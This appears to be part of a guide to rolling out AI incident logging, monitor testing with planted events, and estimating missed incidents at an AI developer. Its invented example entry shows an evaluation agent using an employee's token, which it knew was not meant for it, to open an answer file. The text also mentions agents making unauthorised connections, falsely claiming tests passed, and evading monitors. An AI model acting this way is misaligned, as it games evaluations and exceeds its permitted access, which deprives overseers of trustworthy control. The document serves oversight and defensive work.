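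The closest thing to a rollout guide is an appendix to *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. The appendix lists four "implementation phases", with success metrics for each, but the phases are preparation, detection, recovery and review, which are the steps of handling one incident. Some of the metrics would be useful, such as the reduction in recurring incidents, but others mostly measure paperwork, such as how comprehensive the glossary is. The appendix also sets no thresholds for moving from one phase to the next.

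Maturity models describe how an organisation progresses from improvised to well-run practice, but the published ones cover subjects other than incident logging and safety metrics at AI developers. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) covers adopting AI in general. SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, published a model for companies whose employees adopt AI tools faster than the security team can write policy. NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including incident monitoring.

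Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI developers that introduced logging in stages with those that introduced it all at once. The support for stages comes from practice in older fields, such as the phases in aviation's safety manual, and from the limits on reviewers' time.

### What applies to everyone from the first day

All 600 people can report serious incidents through a channel that reaches the engineer already on call for outages. That engineer can stop any test or training run without asking permission. The company lists a few triggers: an agent reaches the internet or another organisation's systems without permission, someone or something tampers with a monitor, a model's weights leave the company, or somebody may get hurt.

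*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a similar short list for governments, which includes loss of developer control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Escalation would start before anyone has confirmed harm, because there may be little time to intervene. The same reasoning applies inside a company. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the person in charge of an incident consults lawyers about taking a model offline. That makes sense for a product customers depend on, but an engineer who sees a test agent scanning a stranger's network should stop the agent first and consult lawyers afterwards.

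The engineer also needs to know how to stop it. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. For an evaluation, the plan might be to cut the network connection, pause every agent in the same environment, copy the machine's state and call the safety lead. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, the US agencies' October practices also call for a shutdown policy for when the monitors fail.

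The company starts keeping transcripts and network logs immediately because it can't recover them later. If each transcript takes up 2 megabytes, a year of evaluations at 40,000 sessions a week needs about 4 terabytes, which is cheap to store. Saving a 20-gigabyte copy of the machine after every session would take 800 terabytes a week, so the company deletes each copy after a day unless the session is flagged. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to reconcile such records with their privacy rules and deletion schedules before an incident.

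The legal duties also apply from the first day, so the safety lead and a lawyer prepare a template for the first notice, which is due within 72 hours, and a faster procedure for emergencies. If the company has signed the EU code, it must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has called reporting incidents a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no enforcement mechanism or penalty has been specified.

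### Three stages

| | Stage one: January–March 2027 | Stage two: April–September 2027 | Stage three: from October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The 25 people who run agent evaluations | Training, and staff's own use of agents | All 600 staff, and customers' use where privacy terms allow |
| Owner | A safety lead from outside the evaluation team | The safety lead; the head of engineering supplies session counts and monitoring data | The safety lead, who reports to a board committee |
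| Reviewer hours per week | 35 | 74 | 128 |
| What staff get back | A reply within five working days; a monthly list of fixes | Also, whether a monitor caught what they reported | Also, the company's figures before it publishes them |
| Condition for moving on | 90% of replies are on time; two reviewers agree on the severity of 24 entries out of 30; at least one fix has passed a retest | No unread flag is more than two weeks old; the company has tested its monitors on each kind of agent | None; outside reviewers check the programme every year |
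| Condition for stopping or simplifying | Unread flags pile up for three weeks: monitor fewer kinds of behaviour | Fewer than one entry in 50 leads to a change: count common failures and investigate only a few | Teams reclassify incidents to improve a published figure: withdraw the figure and keep the log |

These workload estimates assume 15 minutes for each flag, 30 minutes for each staff report and 12 hours for each investigation. In stage one, 80 flags, six reports and one investigation a week take 35 hours, or about one full-time job. Stage two has 160 flags, 20 reports and two investigations a week. In stage three, 240 flags, 40 reports and four investigations a week need more than three full-time reviewers.

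None of the conditions for moving to the next stage requires a low number of incidents, because a team could meet such a condition by reporting less. Stage two starts on 1 April even if stage one has missed a condition, unless the board accepts a written reason for waiting. Without this deadline, a busy company could leave the programme in its pilot stage for years.

### A pilot with a six-field form

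The evaluation team goes first because most of the known break-ins of 2026 began in evaluations. Before collecting anything, the safety lead uses the Goal Question Metric method to decide what the team wants to know. Reports go into the ticket system that the team already uses for software bugs, under a new label. The form has six fields:

1. What happened?
2. When did it happen, and is that time known, estimated or unknown?
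3. Which run, model version and environment?
4. Did an agent take the action, and had anyone told it to?
5. What did it reach, or what could it have reached?
6. Is it still happening?

The form has no field for the cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Commission's template asks for only a likely cause at first and leaves the definitive cause to the final report. The reviewer, rather than the reporter, chooses the category and severity. Microsoft warns that if a classification lacks the right categories, reports end up under "other" and their information is lost, so the safety lead rereads the entries under "other" each month and adds a new category when several look alike.

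The model version is easy to record when an incident happens but hard to reconstruct later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the exact version and logging what changed in each one. Manifold Security, a firm that tracks misbehaving agents, found that only 12% of 59 public incidents were reported with the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Some developers probably had this information and chose not to publish it.

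Developers still need staff reports after the monitors are running. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were failures of live services, so the share could be quite different for agents in a test environment.

### Testing the monitors with planted events

In March the safety lead plants 40 harmless test events among the evaluations. In some, an agent has secret instructions to try a forbidden connection to a server that the company controls. In others, a colleague edits a copy of a transcript so that the agent falsely claims its tests passed. The people who review flags don't know which events are planted, and the safety lead removes the planted events from the incident count afterwards.

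If the monitors catch 26 of the 40 planted events, the detection rate is 65%. With so few events, the result depends partly on luck, and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78%. Suppose the monitors also found 13 real breaches that quarter. Dividing 13 by 65% gives an estimate of 20 real breaches in total, and the ends of the interval give 17 and 26. Planting 160 events would narrow the interval to about 57–72% but take four times as much work.

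The average detection rate can hide large differences between types of event, which the interval doesn't show. If the monitors caught 18 of 20 forbidden connections but only eight of 20 false claims, the average of 65% would combine rates of 90% and 40%. The safety lead should then improve detection of false claims first. Real events may also be harder to catch than planted ones, especially if an agent is trying to hide something.

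### One entry from flag to closed action

Severity in this invented entry runs from 1 (most serious) to 4. The reviewer filled in the form because the report came from a monitor.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | During a coding test, an agent found an employee's access token in a shared folder and used it to open the answer file |
| When | 9 February 2027, 02:14 (known) |
| Run, model and environment | Run 8841, model 4.2-r7, coding environment 12; links to the transcript and the file server's own log |
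| Agent's action? Instructed? | Yes; no |
| What it reached | The answer file; the token would also have opened customer records |
| Still happening? | Yes, until the reviewer paused the run at 09:25 |
| Detection | Monitor's flag at 02:31; first person to read it at 09:10 |
| Classification | Control incident; severity 3, raised to 2 on 10 February because of the customer records |
| First explanation, 9 February | The agent ignored its instructions |
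| Revised explanation, 16 February | A setup script had copied the folder into the test environment; the agent's reasoning shows that it knew the token was not meant for it |
| Similar cases | A search of 6,200 sessions found three agents that had tried other tokens and failed |
| Actions and owners | Cancel the token (on-call engineer, 9 February); remove shared folders from every environment (evaluations, 19 February); alert the on-call engineer whenever an agent uses a token that nobody gave it (security, 26 February) |
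| Retest, 1 March | The folder was absent in a replay; a planted token triggered an alert within four minutes |
| Used in training? | No |
| Closed | 2 March, by the safety lead, with a note to the evaluation team |

The monitor flagged the event within 17 minutes, but nobody read the flag until almost seven hours after the event. The monitor had graded the event as moderate, so nobody got a call at night. The new alert fixes this, and is arguably more useful than cancelling the token.

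Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count repeats of the same failure as one incident or several. This company keeps one entry per cause, with the number of sessions recorded in it, so it can count either way. The entry contains one control incident and three near misses.

### Training, internal use and the events nobody saw

Stage two is too large to start everywhere at once. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers concentrate on their highest-risk internal systems. The company starts with agents that can change training code or the monitors, then covers those that can reach customer data, and leaves agents that draft emails until last. The paper also warns that internal models change through many small, short-lived variants, which can add up to a much riskier system, so the company ranks its agents again by risk each month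 and whenever an agent gets new permissions.

By the summer the company has enough events to estimate how many it is missing. Suppose staff report 30 events in a quarter and monitors find 50, with 15 events in common. The monitors found half of the events that staff reported, so their 50 imply a total of 100, by the same reasoning as for the English hospital's reports and case notes:

estimated total = 30 × 50 ÷ 15 = 100

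events seen = 30 + 50 − 15 = 65

estimated unseen = 100 − 65 = 35

Chance alone could put the total between about 70 and 125. The larger problem is that staff and monitors both tend to catch the obvious cases, such as an agent that crashes a server, and miss the same subtle ones. The figures below would produce the same three counts.

| | Obvious events | Subtle events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
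| Real events | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Reported by staff | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by monitors | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| In both | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Unseen | 7 | 88 | 95 |

The company would estimate 35 unseen events when there were really 95. Nearly all the overlap comes from the obvious events, so the monitors appear to find half of all events when they find less than a third. Estimating the obvious events and the rest separately would give the right totals of 40 and 120. But the second estimate depends on just two shared events, and with three it would drop to 80.

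Other errors push the estimate too high. The overlap shrinks if staff don't report events they assume a monitor has caught, or if reviewers fail to recognise that a report and a flag describe the same event. Missing three of the 15 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 125. The safety lead should therefore have someone check the matches by hand, and ask staff to report events whether or not a monitor flagged them.

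### Published figures and outside review

In stage three, the company publishes the number of confirmed incidents per million sessions, always alongside the share of planted events it detected. It also publishes how long it takes to discover incidents and then to tell those affected. The median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days in Manifold's collection, which gives the company a rough standard to beat, although the collection leaves out incidents that nobody disclosed.

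An outside reviewer checks a sample of closed entries, weighted towards the serious ones, to see whether each fix is still in place. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests using independent databases to cross-check what companies report. The reviewer could check whether the log includes every public incident involving the company's models. CoSAI recommends quarterly practice exercises, and the reviewer could watch one.

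### Severe events outside the pilot

From January to March the pilot covers 25 people, but a severe event could just as easily begin in training. If half of the company's severe events happen in evaluations, monitors that catch 65% of those would catch about 33% of the total. This seems a strong argument for switching everything on in January.

The whole programme needs 128 reviewer hours a week, but in January the company has 35, enough for about 27% of the work. If reviewers took flags in no particular order, they would read 27% of the 65% of severe events that monitors catch, or about 18% of all severe events, which is less than the pilot achieves with the same staff.

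The result depends on having one reviewer. With 128 hours available, the company-wide programme would catch 65%, twice as much as the pilot. A developer that can move three trained people to the work in December has little reason to wait until October. The objection also holds if reviewers can identify the severe flags without reading the rest.

The company should add a few company-wide alarms to its first-day measures for signs that need almost no interpretation: traffic from a machine that is supposed to be offline, a gap in a log, or the use of a canary. A canary is a decoy, such as a password that opens nothing and nobody has a reason to use. The October practices recommend canaries for catching agents that have left their permitted area, according to the National Law Review. These alarms should be rare enough for the on-call engineer to check every one, so only the flags that need judgement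 have to wait for stages two and three.

An agent could still do serious damage without setting off any of them, for example by using its normal permissions to weaken a safety test. Until April, the company would depend on a colleague noticing it, which is a weakness of the plan. Small reports are worth reading for the same reason. UA.News reports that Anthropic's test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, so investigating the first might have prevented the rest.

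### A company of 30 people

A company of 30 people probably builds on another developer's model. California's law applies only above a threshold of training compute, so such a company may have few legal duties under it. It also doesn't need to introduce logging in stages. It can start everyone on one shared incident list in a day, with the same six fields, and give two people a combined three hours a week to read it.

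Most of the company's effort should go into preparation. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends four steps before anything goes wrong: list every account and key that the AI system uses, map where its data goes, write down how it fails, and decide which parts the company can shut off without stopping its business. The company should also check that its contract with the model's developer, which may hold the only full transcripts, states how long the developer keeps them and how soon it must notify the company of an incident.

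Planted events work better here as practice than as measurement. If the company catches seven out of ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, but it has still found three gaps to fix. Nobody can report anonymously among 30 people, so accusations should go to someone outside the company, such as a non-executive director or a lawyer.

### A company with a mature security team

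A developer with an experienced security team already has on-call staff, severity levels and rules for handling evidence. A second logging system would split the incident record. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) explains that NIST's guidance used to help organisations set up incident response as a new function, but now treats it as an integral part of their security strategy. Such a developer can add the question about uninstructed actions to its existing form and, if it has enough reviewers, begin stages one and two together in January.

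The security team's main weakness is likely to be a habit of looking for attackers. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm, analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. The sample predates today's agents, and successful attacks may stay out of the news, but the finding is still a reason not to close a case just because nobody broke in. Someone who studies model behaviour should therefore join the team's daily triage, with the authority to keep a case open after the team has ruled out an attack.
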